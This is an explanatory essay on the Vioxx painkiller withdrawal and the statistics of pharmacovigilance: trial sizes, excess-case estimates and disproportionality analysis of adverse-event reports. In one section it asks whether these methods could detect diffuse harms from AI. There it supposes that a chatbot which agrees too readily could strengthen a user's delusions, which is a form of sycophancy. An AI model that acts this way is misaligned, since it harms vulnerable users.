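# Vioxx, drug safety surveillance and the detection of diffuse harms from AI

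## Vioxx, drug safety monitoring and the question for AI

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that the American drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 for arthritis and acute pain. It raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck stopped selling it, and that its withdrawal was the largest of any prescription drug up to then.

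Merck withdrew Vioxx because of a randomised trial, APPROVe, rather than reports from worried doctors and patients. The trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps, and chance decided which participants got the drug and which got a dummy pill (a placebo). Merck (2004) gave the trial as its reason on the day of the withdrawal, and Europe's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency (2004), gave the same account a few days later. In *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) called the trial "an unexpected source" for the decision.

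Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harmful effects of medicines after they go on sale. It developed in response to disasters. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) begins with a 1937 American medicine that killed at least 107 people. Its maker had never tested the solvent, which was poisonous. The paper then discusses thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. These injuries led to the World Health Organization's international monitoring programme of 1963. AI systems now have hundreds of millions of users, and some of the harms people fear from them would resemble the harm from Vioxx more than a poisoning. This is why there is interest in whether drug safety methods would work on AI.

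### How the drug worked, and why it might cause clots

Vioxx was a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking the production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and inflammation. The body makes prostaglandins using an enzyme called cyclo-oxygenase, which has two versions. COX-1 is active in many tissues all the time and helps protect the stomach lining. COX-2 appears mostly where there is inflammation. Older NSAIDs block both, so people who take them for years for sore joints risk ulcers and bleeding. Doctors had clear evidence of this stomach damage by 1938, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022). Vioxx and the other drugs in its class, the "coxibs", were meant to relieve pain without causing ulcers by blocking COX-2 and leaving COX-1 alone.

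When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1999) announced its approval of Vioxx, it described the stomach benefit as "hoped" for. Doctors using endoscopes had found fewer stomach ulcers in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking a high dose of ibuprofen. But many ulcers found this way heal without the patient noticing them. The FDA therefore kept the standard stomach warning on the label, pending a larger study of serious complications. Merck's larger study, VIGOR, produced the first strong warning that Vioxx might harm the heart.

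The FDA also noted in 1999 that Vioxx, unlike many older NSAIDs, did not affect the clumping of platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. This is half of the theory of how the drug could cause heart attacks, although it sounds like an advantage for patients at risk of bleeding.

The theory concerns thromboxane and prostacyclin, which have opposite effects. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump and narrows blood vessels. Prostacyclin, a prostaglandin, widens the vessels and keeps platelets from clumping. Researchers had assumed that the vessel lining made its prostacyclin mainly with COX-1, which would mean that a coxib affected neither substance. But in 1999 the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that Vioxx and its rival celecoxib both suppressed prostacyclin in healthy volunteers. Aspirin and the older NSAIDs reduce both substances, while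 a coxib reduces only prostacyclin, which favours clotting. FitzGerald argued in 2004 that this one mechanism could raise blood pressure, speed up the hardening of arteries and make a clot more dangerous when a fatty deposit in an artery ruptured.

Not everyone expected harm. Inflammation contributes to heart disease, and Langton and colleagues described a rival hypothesis that blocking COX-2 in the fatty deposits in arteries would reduce inflammation there and perhaps even prevent heart attacks. The simple picture of a tipped balance has also needed correction since. According to the review *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a drug must block more than 95% of COX-1 activity before platelets clump noticeably less, and only aspirin and sometimes high-dose naproxen do this. The effect on platelets alone therefore cannot explain why most older NSAIDs carry a lower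 risk, and the review treats how strongly a drug blocks COX-2 as the most important factor. Researchers also still disagree about where the body makes the prostacyclin in question, as *Widening the Prostacyclin Paradigm* explains. The pharmacology of 1999 therefore gave good reason to look for heart attacks, but it could not show whether the drug caused any, or how many.

### From approval to withdrawal

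The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999 (*Drug Approvals for May 1999*, 1999). The first approved uses were osteoarthritis (the common form of arthritis, in which joints wear down), acute pain and menstrual pain. Celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, had reached the market that February. El-Malah and colleagues put first-year sales at about $1.5 billion for Celebrex and $400 million for Vioxx. Merck caught up by advertising, and in 2000 no drug had a larger advertising budget than Vioxx. Worldwide sales had reached $2.5 billion by 2003, and Merck marketed the drug in more than 80 countries in all.

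The warnings about Vioxx came early. Merck released the VIGOR results in March 2000, and FDA's outside advisers met to discuss the heart risk on 8 February 2001. In April 2002 FDA approved a label with information about that risk and also approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. The drug stayed on sale for more than two years after that, while the argument continued. Merck contacted FDA about the halted polyp trial on 27 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September.

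Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order from FDA, and said it believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label. In 2005 the company asked what it would have to submit if it decided to bring Vioxx back, and FDA sent a list of the safety analyses it would need. Merck never carried them out. The approval remained in force until 13 September 2022, when FDA withdrew it at Merck's request (*Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Applications*, 2022).

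### What trials before approval can miss

Regulators expect the trials before approval to miss some harms. *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (European Medicines Agency, 1995), the international standard for drugs intended for long-term use, calls for about 1,500 people in all, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. It states that such a programme will not characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

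Suppose a drug causes a serious event in 3% of patients each year. The chance that 100 patients all get through a year without one is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%. So if none of the 100 has the event, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. The guideline offers only this weak assurance, and a drug that gave 2% of its users a heart attack every year could still pass. If an event affects 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 22% chance of seeing no cases even among 1,500 patients. A single case would prove little if the event also happens to people who have never taken the drug.

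Merck tested Vioxx on more patients than the guideline required. About 5,000 patients took the drug before approval, and their records did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke, as FDA's Sandra Kweder told the US Senate in November 2004. But the guideline is based on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months, and Merck reported that the extra heart attacks and strokes in APPROVe began only after 18 months. The guideline makes an exception for drugs that might add to an illness that is already common, because trials of these drugs may need more patients to detect a rise above the usual level. Vioxx fits this exception well, since heart attacks and strokes are common. However, the exception applies only if someone is already concerned about the risk, and the evidence on prostacyclin was only just coming out in the year Vioxx was approved.

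The numbers have not grown since. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, the median number of people who had taken a medicine before approval was 1,787, and for medicines intended for long-term use it was 2,253. Only 54% of the long-term medicines demonstrably met the six-month recommendation, but the true share may be higher because the public documents did not give the six-month figure for more than a third of them. Across all the medicines, the median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on, when many approvals were for rare diseases and narrowly targeted treatments.

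Later evidence has to settle the questions that early trials leave open, and for Vioxx it came from three sources. Doctors, patients and companies submitted spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm. Merck ran further trials, most of them to support new uses for the drug. Researchers also searched medical records, including those of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, to compare people who had taken Vioxx with people who had taken other painkillers. Spontaneous reports are cheap and cover everyone who takes a drug, but they are better suited to detecting rare and startling events than common ones such as heart attacks. Record searches cover huge numbers of ordinary patients, but the groups being compared also differ in smoking, blood pressure and much else. Randomised trials deal with those differences, but they take years and include a limited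 number of volunteers.

### Measuring a harm

An adverse event is any bad outcome that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A man who takes Vioxx on Monday and has a heart attack on Friday has had an adverse event, even if he would have had the heart attack without the drug. A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove the link. Researchers need rates to get from adverse events to a signal, and from a signal to a conclusion.

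In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people take a painkiller for one year and 15 of them have heart attacks. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so the rate is 15 heart attacks per 10,000 person-years. Interpreting this rate requires the background rate, which is how often heart attacks occur in comparable people who do not take the drug. If 10,000 such people have 10 heart attacks in a year, the relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, 15/10 or 1.5, which means users have heart attacks 50% more often.

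With so few cases, though, chance could produce that result. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.7 to 3.3, so the drug might protect the heart or might more than triple the risk. If both groups were ten times as large, with 150 heart attacks against 100, the relative risk would still be 1.5, but the interval would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.9. Chance would then be a poor explanation, because the interval would no longer include 1, the value for no effect.

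Two cautions apply to Vioxx in particular. First, counting person-years gives the same weight to 10,000 people followed for one year as to 1,000 people followed for ten, so a large amount of short-term use can hide a harm that takes 18 months to appear. Second, a comparison group taking another drug doesn't show the background rate directly, as a placebo group would, because the other drug may itself raise or lower the risk. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, which allowed years of argument over what its result meant.

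### Diffuse harm, and the question for AI

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on live television 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Within a week President Reagan had appointed a commission of inquiry, and by June it had traced the accident to a failed seal in a booster rocket. It was obvious that something had gone wrong, without any comparison to a background rate. Investigators had a single event and its wreckage to examine, and no official could have ignored it.

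Vioxx did far more damage, but the damage was harder to see. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004) estimates 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases in the United States alone. Each case looked like an ordinary heart attack, often in an older person with arthritis, and the patient's doctor could not tell whether the drug was to blame. This is diffuse harm, which is spread thinly over many people and is visible in rates but seldom provable in any single case. Thalidomide harmed far fewer people, but its harm was easier to notice because the malformations it caused were rare and striking. Its German maker withdrew it on 27 November 1961, nine days after doctors discussed its part in the malformations at a conference, according to Coca and colleagues.

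Several suspected harms of AI systems could be diffuse in this sense. Some users may come to depend emotionally on a chatbot and let their friendships lapse. A chatbot that agrees too readily may strengthen the delusions of someone who is losing touch with reality. An assistant that repeatedly makes the same small mistake in medical or financial advice may leave many people slightly worse off, hardly any of whom could say why. Loneliness, psychosis and bad financial decisions all existed before chatbots, so these harms would have to show up as a rise above a background rate, as the heart attacks did.

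Could the reports, trials and record searches built for drugs find such a rise? Vioxx was in some ways an easy case, because it was one molecule, prescribed in a few fixed doses, and a heart attack usually leaves a hospital record. A chatbot has no standard dose, its maker may change the model from one month to the next, and there are no pharmacy records of who has used it.

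## Why a risk spread over millions of people is hard to see

Even with fixed doses and hospital records, the harm from Vioxx was hard to see, mostly because the heart attacks it caused were mixed in with those that would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 people take the drug for a year and 16 have heart attacks, while 8 of 1,000 similar people who do not take it have one. The relative risk is 2, so half of the users' heart attacks are excess cases, beyond the number expected without the drug. But no doctor can say which eight, because all 16 patients have the same kind of blocked artery and most have other risk factors, such as age, smoking or high blood pressure.

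Among drug users' cases, the share in excess of what would be expected without the drug is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. This share is four-fifths at a relative risk of 5 and one-sixth at 1.2. A share of four-fifths is a good reason to suspect the drug in a particular patient, but it comes from comparing groups, and no test on the patient can confirm the suspicion.

Merck made use of this difficulty. Its spokesman Chris Loder said that because heart attacks and strokes occur in the general population, nobody could say Vioxx had caused one in a particular user, according to *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004), a news digest on the website of PNHP, an American doctors' group. Loder was right about individual patients, but researchers can still estimate the number of excess cases.

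A doctor's own practice would have given little warning. If a doctor had 50 patients on the standard dose all year, and the background rate was 8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, the doctor would expect one heart attack among them every two and a half years without the drug, and two in the same period with it. Nobody could notice that difference from memory. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) points out that a doctor in the early 2000s was very unlikely to connect a heart attack with Vioxx at all.

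Thalidomide's rare malformations were a much clearer warning to doctors. Graham put the number of affected children at 5,000 to 10,000, many with missing or severely shortened limbs. Suppose such a defect normally occurs once in 100,000 births. An obstetrician who delivers 200 babies a year would expect one case in 500 years, and the chance of two in the same year is about two in a million. Two cases would be enough to start a search for the cause, and the mothers' medicines would be an obvious place to look. A very high relative risk also makes it easier to attribute a case to the drug. If the relative risk is 100, 99 of every 100 cases among exposed babies are excess, so a doctor who blames the drug for a single case will almost always be right.

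### Rebuilding the estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases

Graham worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety and became worried about Vioxx when Merck's VIGOR trial appeared in 2000. Graham told the Senate that a national disaster needed three ingredients: millions of users, a fairly common illness, and a drug that made the illness even slightly more common. The first two were already certain. The same three ingredients, multiplied together, give the size of the harm:

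excess cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Graham and seven co-authors published the best-known estimate in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). They concluded that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States, counting sudden cardiac deaths and heart attacks that led to hospital admission. Most of the paper analyses Kaiser Permanente records, but this estimate uses relative risks from Merck's trials.

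American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, and 17.6% of them were for the high dose, more than 25 mg a day. The paper does not state how long it assumed each prescription lasted. The inferred length is about 25 days, which reproduces the published range and gives roughly 1.3 million person-years at the high dose and 6.0 million at the standard dose.

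The researchers took a relative risk of 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the standard dose from APPROVe. They took one background rate of 7.9 cases per 1,000 person-years from a trial of celecoxib, and another of 12.4 from a study of patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

At the lower background rate, the high dose adds about 32 cases (7.9 × 4) per 1,000 person-years, or 41,000 in all. The standard dose adds 7.9 cases per 1,000 person-years, or 47,500 in all, which brings the total to about 88,000. The higher background rate gives about 138,000, which matches the published upper figure to within rounding. The high dose accounts for nearly half of the excess cases, although it made up fewer than one in five prescriptions.

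### How far the total moves

Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the others as they were, gives these totals:

| Assumption changed | Excess US cases |
|---|---|
| None (25 days per prescription) | 88,000–138,000 |
| 30 days per prescription | 106,000–166,000 |
| Relative risks from the Kaiser records (3.58 high dose, 1.47 standard) | 49,000–76,000 |
| High-dose excess as measured in VIGOR, about 6 per 1,000 person-years | 55,000–82,000 |
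| Background rate in the Kaiser records, 3.5 per 1,000 person-years | about 40,000 |

Loder objected that the harm could not be reliably estimated because there was no reliable way to measure how much Vioxx people had actually taken. Actual use is uncertain, since some patients don't take all their pills, but adding or subtracting five days per prescription changes the total by only a fifth. The relative risks and the background rate affect the estimate more.

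The relative risk of 5 is the most doubtful input. In the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of the November 2004 hearing, the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty gives VIGOR's heart attack rates as 0.74 per 100 person-years on Vioxx and 0.15 on naproxen, an excess of about 6 per 1,000 person-years. The published estimate implies an excess of 32 to 50 at the same dose, because it applies the fivefold ratio to people whose background risk was five to eight times as high as that of VIGOR's naproxen group. Some of the difference is reasonable, because VIGOR excluded patients with recent heart trouble and patients taking aspirin, and the rates Psaty gives leave out sudden deaths. But nobody had shown that the ratio stayed at 5 in patients at higher risk.

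The Kaiser background rate of 3.5 is probably too low for Vioxx users. It comes from a group who mostly took ibuprofen and were younger than the Vioxx users, whose own rate without the drug would have been higher.

Graham's first estimate was much lower. In an FDA memo of 30 September 2004, he estimated 27,785 excess cases, based on 92.8 million prescriptions up to 2003 and a comparison with Celebrex in the Kaiser records. He later called this figure extremely conservative and argued that FDA should accept the relative risks from Merck's trials, since it always claimed that randomised trials gave the best data. In the memo, which is reprinted in *Drug Recalls*, he had already written that a fairly small increase in risk can do great damage when the outcome is serious and not rare.

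The FDA's leadership rejected the higher range. Steven Galson, the acting director of its drug centre, called Graham's estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. The arithmetic is sound, though, and the reasonable objections are to its inputs.

One of those objections, Merck's claim that the first 18 months of use were safe, would reduce the estimate to a small fraction of 88,000 if it were true. About 20 million Americans took Vioxx for a total of 7.3 million person-years, or just over four months each on average, so most of them would have stopped before the risk began. Graham's team believed the risk began early, and noted that Vioxx users in the Kaiser records who had heart attacks had been taking it for about 113 days on average. That is weak evidence by itself, because when most people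 take a drug briefly, most of their heart attacks will come early whether or not the drug causes any.

Ignoring length of use can also make the estimated total far too large. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests that 80 million users worldwide could mean 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes, based on an excess of 16 per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. But APPROVe was a three-year trial, so applying its result to everyone who ever took Vioxx assumes that people who used the drug for a few weeks had the same added risk as patients in the trial.

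Estimates of deaths differ even more. Graham thought that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* also estimates about 100,000 heart attacks, but only about 10,000 deaths. The lower figure probably leaves out sudden deaths outside hospital. In the Kaiser records, 11% of patients admitted with a heart attack died, but 27% of cases were fatal when sudden deaths were included.

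The estimated toll therefore stays in the tens of thousands under most reasonable changes to the inputs, unless early use was close to harmless. The exact range is much less certain.

Even at the highest published estimate, the harm from Vioxx would have been hard to detect in national statistics. Graham compared it to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, which would be impossible to miss. The published range works out at about 300 to 500 extra cases a week. According to Brownstein and colleagues, almost a million people a year go to hospital with heart attacks nationwide, or roughly 19,000 a week, so Vioxx would have raised the total by only about 2%.

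Brownstein and colleagues nevertheless found a much larger change at two Boston hospitals, where the rate of heart attack admissions was 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale than before and after. The rate fell back soon after the withdrawal, as would be expected if the drug was responsible. But the rise looks too large and too early for Vioxx alone to explain. By January 2000 admissions were already 9% above the expected level, although American pharmacies had dispensed fewer than 5 million Vioxx prescriptions by the end of 1999. Celebrex was also on sale and may have contributed. The researchers acknowledge that studies comparing whole populations over time are weak evidence of cause, since anything else that changed in those years could have affected the rate.

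### How many events a trial needs

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison, but enough patients must have heart attacks for the groups to be usefully compared. The number of patients matters mainly because it determines how many heart attacks the trial will record.

Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the relative risk, ln RR, which is zero when a drug has no effect. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and records *d* events in total. Chance alone typically moves the measured ln RR by about 2/√*d*, its standard error. Under the usual two-sided 5% test, a result is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers also want a good chance of getting a significant result when the harm is real. This chance is the trial's power, and they commonly aim for 80%, which requires the true ln RR to lie another 0.84 standard errors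 out, or 2.8 in all. Setting ln RR equal to 2.8 × 2/√*d* and solving for *d* gives an approximate rule:

events needed ≈ 31.4/(ln RR)²

For a relative risk of 2, this is about 65 events. Suppose the background rate is 0.78 per 100 person-years, close to the lower rate in Graham's estimate. The rate is then 1.56 in the group on the drug and 1.17 on average across both groups, so 65 events take about 5,600 person-years. The table repeats this calculation for smaller risks. The last column shows how many excess cases there would have been if each relative risk had applied to all 7.3 million person-years of American Vioxx use, at the two background rates in Graham's estimate.

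| Relative risk | Events needed | Person-years needed | Excess US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 5,600 | 58,000–91,000 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 20,000 | 29,000–45,000 |
| 1.2 | 945 | 110,000 | 12,000–18,000 |
| 1.05 | 13,000 | 1.6 million | 2,900–4,500 |

As the relative risk falls from 2 to 1.2, the number of people harmed drops to a fifth, but the trial needed to detect the risk becomes about twenty times as large. At 1.2 it would need some 37,000 people for three years. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the Senate that the company planned to combine the data from three large placebo-controlled trials, which had about 24,000 patients in total. Even combined, those trials would probably have been too small to detect a relative risk of 1.2, which could have harmed more than 10,000 Americans. At 1.05 a trial would need more than half a million people for three years, and no company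 runs trials that large to check a painkiller's safety.

Short trials provide almost no information about heart attacks. Psaty told the senators that researchers can test pain relief in a few hundred patients over six weeks. At the background rate used above, the expected number of heart attacks among 400 patients over six weeks is less than 0.5. Before approval, FDA's medical reviewer noticed more heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx than on placebo in the six-week studies. There were 12 among 1,631 patients on the drug and 1 among 412 on placebo, a threefold difference in rates. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 23, and one more event in the placebo group would have halved the ratio. The reviewer wrote that a larger database would be needed to settle the question.

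Pooling trials helps less than one might expect from the number of patients. *Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib in osteoarthritis* combined the manufacturer's trials of celecoxib, Vioxx's main rival. Its largest comparison included more than 36,000 patients but only 57 heart attacks, 39 on celecoxib and 18 on other treatments, because most of the trials had one heart attack or none. The rate was about 1.6 times as high on celecoxib, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.8. That result is compatible with no increase in risk and with a near-tripling, so it is not evidence of safety.

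A trial that excludes people with heart disease takes longer to detect a harm to the heart, because healthier volunteers have fewer heart attacks. At the heart attack rate in VIGOR's naproxen group, detecting a relative risk of 2 would take about 29,000 person-years instead of 5,600. VIGOR found a difference within months only because the relative risk was about 5, for which the rule requires just 12 events.

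APPROVe was closer to being too small. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford specialist who had lectured for Merck, told the Senate that the trial was too small to detect a heart attack risk and that it was "a lucky break for patients" that it found one. This slightly overstates the problem, since APPROVe recorded 70 cardiovascular events of all kinds, just above the 65 needed to detect a relative risk of 2. But if the true relative risk had been 1.5, a trial of that size would have missed it more often than not.

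Graham objected to the 5% test. He complained that FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, and compared this to leaving an umbrella at home unless the chance of rain was at least 95%. The comparison is loose, because a significance test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. But Graham was right that a standard designed to keep out useless drugs can also leave harmful ones on sale. Relaxing the test from 5% to 20% would cut the events needed to detect a relative risk of 1.2 from 945 to about 540, still more than seven times as many as APPROVe recorded. One harmless drug in ten would then appear harmful.

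## Reports from doctors and patients, and why they missed the heart attacks

Spontaneous reports from doctors and patients had little influence on what happened to Vioxx. On the day of the withdrawal, Peter Kim, the head of Merck's research laboratories, told financial analysts that the worldwide reporting system had turned up nothing of concern to the company or regulators. Steven Galson of the FDA told journalists the same day that it was "almost impossible" to separate the heart disease a drug causes from the millions of cases that occur every year anyway. Both remarks appear in Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004).

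Galson's explanation holds up well, but Kim's statement is harder to defend. In March 2001, a Dutch drug bulletin had already warned doctors about possible heart problems with Vioxx, based partly on such reports.

### From a patient to a database

In 2000 an 86-year-old Dutch man began taking Vioxx for back pain. He had reportedly been stable since a heart bypass in 1988. Eight hours after the first tablet he developed chest pain. The next day he went into hospital with a large heart attack, and he later died. His family doctor reported the case, which appears in *Rofecoxib en cardiale bijwerkingen* (2000), an assessment by Lareb, the Dutch centre that collects reports of side effects.

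Before any of this could reach a database, the doctor had to suspect Vioxx and take the time to fill in a form. Suspecting Vioxx was probably easier because the pain started only a few hours after the patient took the tablet.

Staff at the centre match the doctor's description to a standard term so a computer can count similar cases. Most large databases now use MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms. It has separate entries for "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and "acute myocardial infarction", so a search for one can miss reports filed under the other.

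National centres also send their reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. VigiBase holds over 40 million reports from more than 180 members, including those from the FDA's system, according to *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026). Nobody can read that many, so software looks for combinations of drug and event that appear more often than expected.

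### How software looks for an excess

Nobody can calculate the rate of heart attacks among people who took a drug from the database alone, because it doesn't record how many people took it. Fifteen reports of heart attacks might come from a thousand users or a million. The database also omits heart attacks that nobody reported and people who took no drug.

Researchers therefore use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an outcome makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Wahab, Pratt and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Time to Adverse Drug Reaction Signals in a Spontaneous Reporting Database*, found that Australia's national database held 650 reports on Vioxx at the end of 2003, 15 of them of heart attacks. Their results imply that heart attacks made up about 0.44% of the reports on all other medicines, which the table shows as 440 in a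 round 100,000.

| | Heart attack | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | a = 15 | b = 635 | 650 |
| All other medicines | c = 440 | d = 99,560 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (15/650) / (440/100,000) = 2.31% / 0.44% ≈ 5.2

British and Australian regulators count a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, is at least 4. Lareb uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, (a/b)/(c/d), which is 5.3 here. For a signal, Lareb requires at least two reports and a 95% confidence interval with a lower limit of at least 1.

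The PRR depends on what else people report about the drug, so a PRR of 5.2 does not mean that Vioxx users had heart attacks 5.2 times as often. If doctors had sent in another 650 reports of swollen ankles, heart attacks' share of the reports would have halved and the PRR would have dropped to 2.6, without any change in the danger to the heart.

The method is also bad at detecting a modest rise in a common illness, even if reporting is perfect. Suppose every bad event reached the database, and Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack and changed nothing else. The PRR would be about 2 when Vioxx was compared with medicines that similar people take, which only just reaches the threshold. A drug that raised the risk by half would never reach it, however many people it harmed.

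Small counts have the opposite effect and make ratios far too large. A big database covers thousands of drugs and thousands of events, and for most drug-event pairs the expected number of reports is well below one. The expected number is what the database would contain if the drug and event were unrelated, and it equals the drug's reports multiplied by the event's reports, divided by all reports. If a pair has an expected count of 0.01, a single report, which could be one doctor's mistaken guess, makes the observed count 100 times the expected one.

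Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by assuming at first that most pairs are unrelated and letting evidence gradually shift that assumption. In a simple version that Tan and colleagues work through, this amounts to adding 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The single report then gives 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9 instead of 100. With 100 reports against an expected 1, the raw ratio would again be 100, but the shrunken ratio would be 67, because 100 reports are much stronger evidence than one.

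Many researchers then use a cautious lower estimate called EB05, the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95% probability under the model. A common threshold for a signal is an EB05 of 2. This screens out many chance results, but it makes a common harm even harder to detect. In the example of perfect reporting, where the true ratio is about 2, EB05 would normally stay below 2 no matter how many reports came in.

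### When VigiBase would have raised the alarm

In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) worked out when the link between Vioxx and heart attacks would have stood out in VigiBase, and whether health records would have shown it sooner.

VigiBase contained no report of a heart attack on Vioxx until the fourth quarter of 2003. EB05 did not pass 2 until the fourth quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal, when it reached 2.94. It then climbed to 48.3 in the third quarter of 2006 and 48.5 in the second quarter of 2008. By the end of 2010 VigiBase contained 2,422 such reports. In 2,260 of them, or 93%, the heart attack had happened before the withdrawal but was reported only afterwards. Such a high share is not very surprising, since hardly anyone was still taking Vioxx in 2006. The delay matters more, because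 reports that arrive two or four years after a drug has been withdrawn cannot protect anyone from it.

For the other half of the study, Patadia and colleagues used seven European databases of health records, covering about 30 million people. Ordinary care generated these records of prescriptions and illnesses, whether or not anyone suspected the drug. In the second half of 2000, they contained 49 heart attacks in people taking Vioxx. The risk relative to time off the drug was 4.5 in the third quarter of that year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.84 to 6.72. It peaked at 4.8 in the next quarter, ran between 3 and 4 in 2001 and between 2 and 3 in 2002, and then settled at around 2. The researchers concluded that health records could have revealed the link about four years before reports did. They acknowledged that data take six months to a year to reach researchers, which makes 2001 a more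 realistic date than 2000.

Both halves of that comparison have a weakness. The method used on the health records did not correct for confounding, which occurs when users and non-users differ in some way besides the product that distorts the comparison. Vioxx users were often older people with arthritis, who have more heart attacks than the general population whatever they take. Florentinus, Heerdink and colleagues wrote in *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* (2005) that it was essential to establish how much heart risk Vioxx users already had compared with people on other painkillers.

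A rough calculation suggests that much of the early relative risk of 4.5 could have come from who was taking the drug. The European users took Vioxx for about 5,562 person-years in 2000, so their 49 heart attacks amount to a rate of 8.8 per 1,000 person-years. Graham's team assumed that similar American patients would have 7.9 to 12.4 serious heart events per 1,000 person-years *without* Vioxx. The comparison is inexact because the countries differ and the American figures include sudden deaths. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that the increased risk might reflect bias instead of a true signal.

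The weakness of the VigiBase study is that the researchers searched for "acute myocardial infarction", "silent myocardial infarction" and "ECG signs of myocardial ischemia", but not for plain "myocardial infarction". Lareb had searched the same WHO database in the autumn of 2000 and listed four reports of "myocardial infarction" on Vioxx, three years before the first report that the later study counted. The narrow search is the most likely reason for the difference, and it may also have made the signal appear later than it should have.

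Four reports are still very few for the whole world, including the United States, where Vioxx had been on sale for well over a year. The European records, from a far smaller population, contained 49 heart attacks in six months among people taking the drug.

The Australian study by Wahab and colleagues suggests what a broader search might have found, because it included both "myocardial infarction" and "acute myocardial infarction". Australia's regulator received its first report of a heart attack on Vioxx in May 2001. It had three by the end of that year and six by the end of 2002, when the PRR was 2.70 and the combination met the Australian definition of a signal. Those six reports would have scored only about 1.1 on the stricter EB05 test, using the simple shrinkage model above. The 15 reports received by the end of 2003 would have scored nearly 3, enough for a signal nine months before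 the withdrawal.

So reports could have produced a signal in at least one country while Vioxx was still on sale. In 2002, though, the signal would have been weak, because it was based on six patients. Wahab and colleagues also knew which drug and which event to look at. A regulator checking every combination of drug and event in the database would see many results this strong by chance. VIGOR had also been public since 2000, so some Australian doctors may have reported heart attacks because they had heard about the trial. Wahab and colleagues warn that publicity may have affected the level of reporting.

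### The Dutch signal of 2000

If Lareb detected a signal in October 2000, as has been claimed, the reporting system would look much better. The claim traces back to the same assessment that describes the 86-year-old man. Lareb had received 62 reports on Vioxx by 23 October 2000. Eight concerned suspected heart problems, and four of those patients had died. The centre calculated a reporting odds ratio of 12.4 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 35) and found almost the same ratio when it compared Vioxx only with other drugs of its type.

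That ratio is for deaths, not heart attacks. Deaths made up about 1 in 16 of the Dutch reports on Vioxx and, going by the ratio, about 1 in 180 of those on other medicines. Only the man with the bypass had a confirmed heart attack. A woman of 63 had chest pain after each of two tablets and died within hours of the second, but there was no autopsy. A man of 82 died suddenly four days after starting the drug, perhaps from a disturbed heart rhythm.

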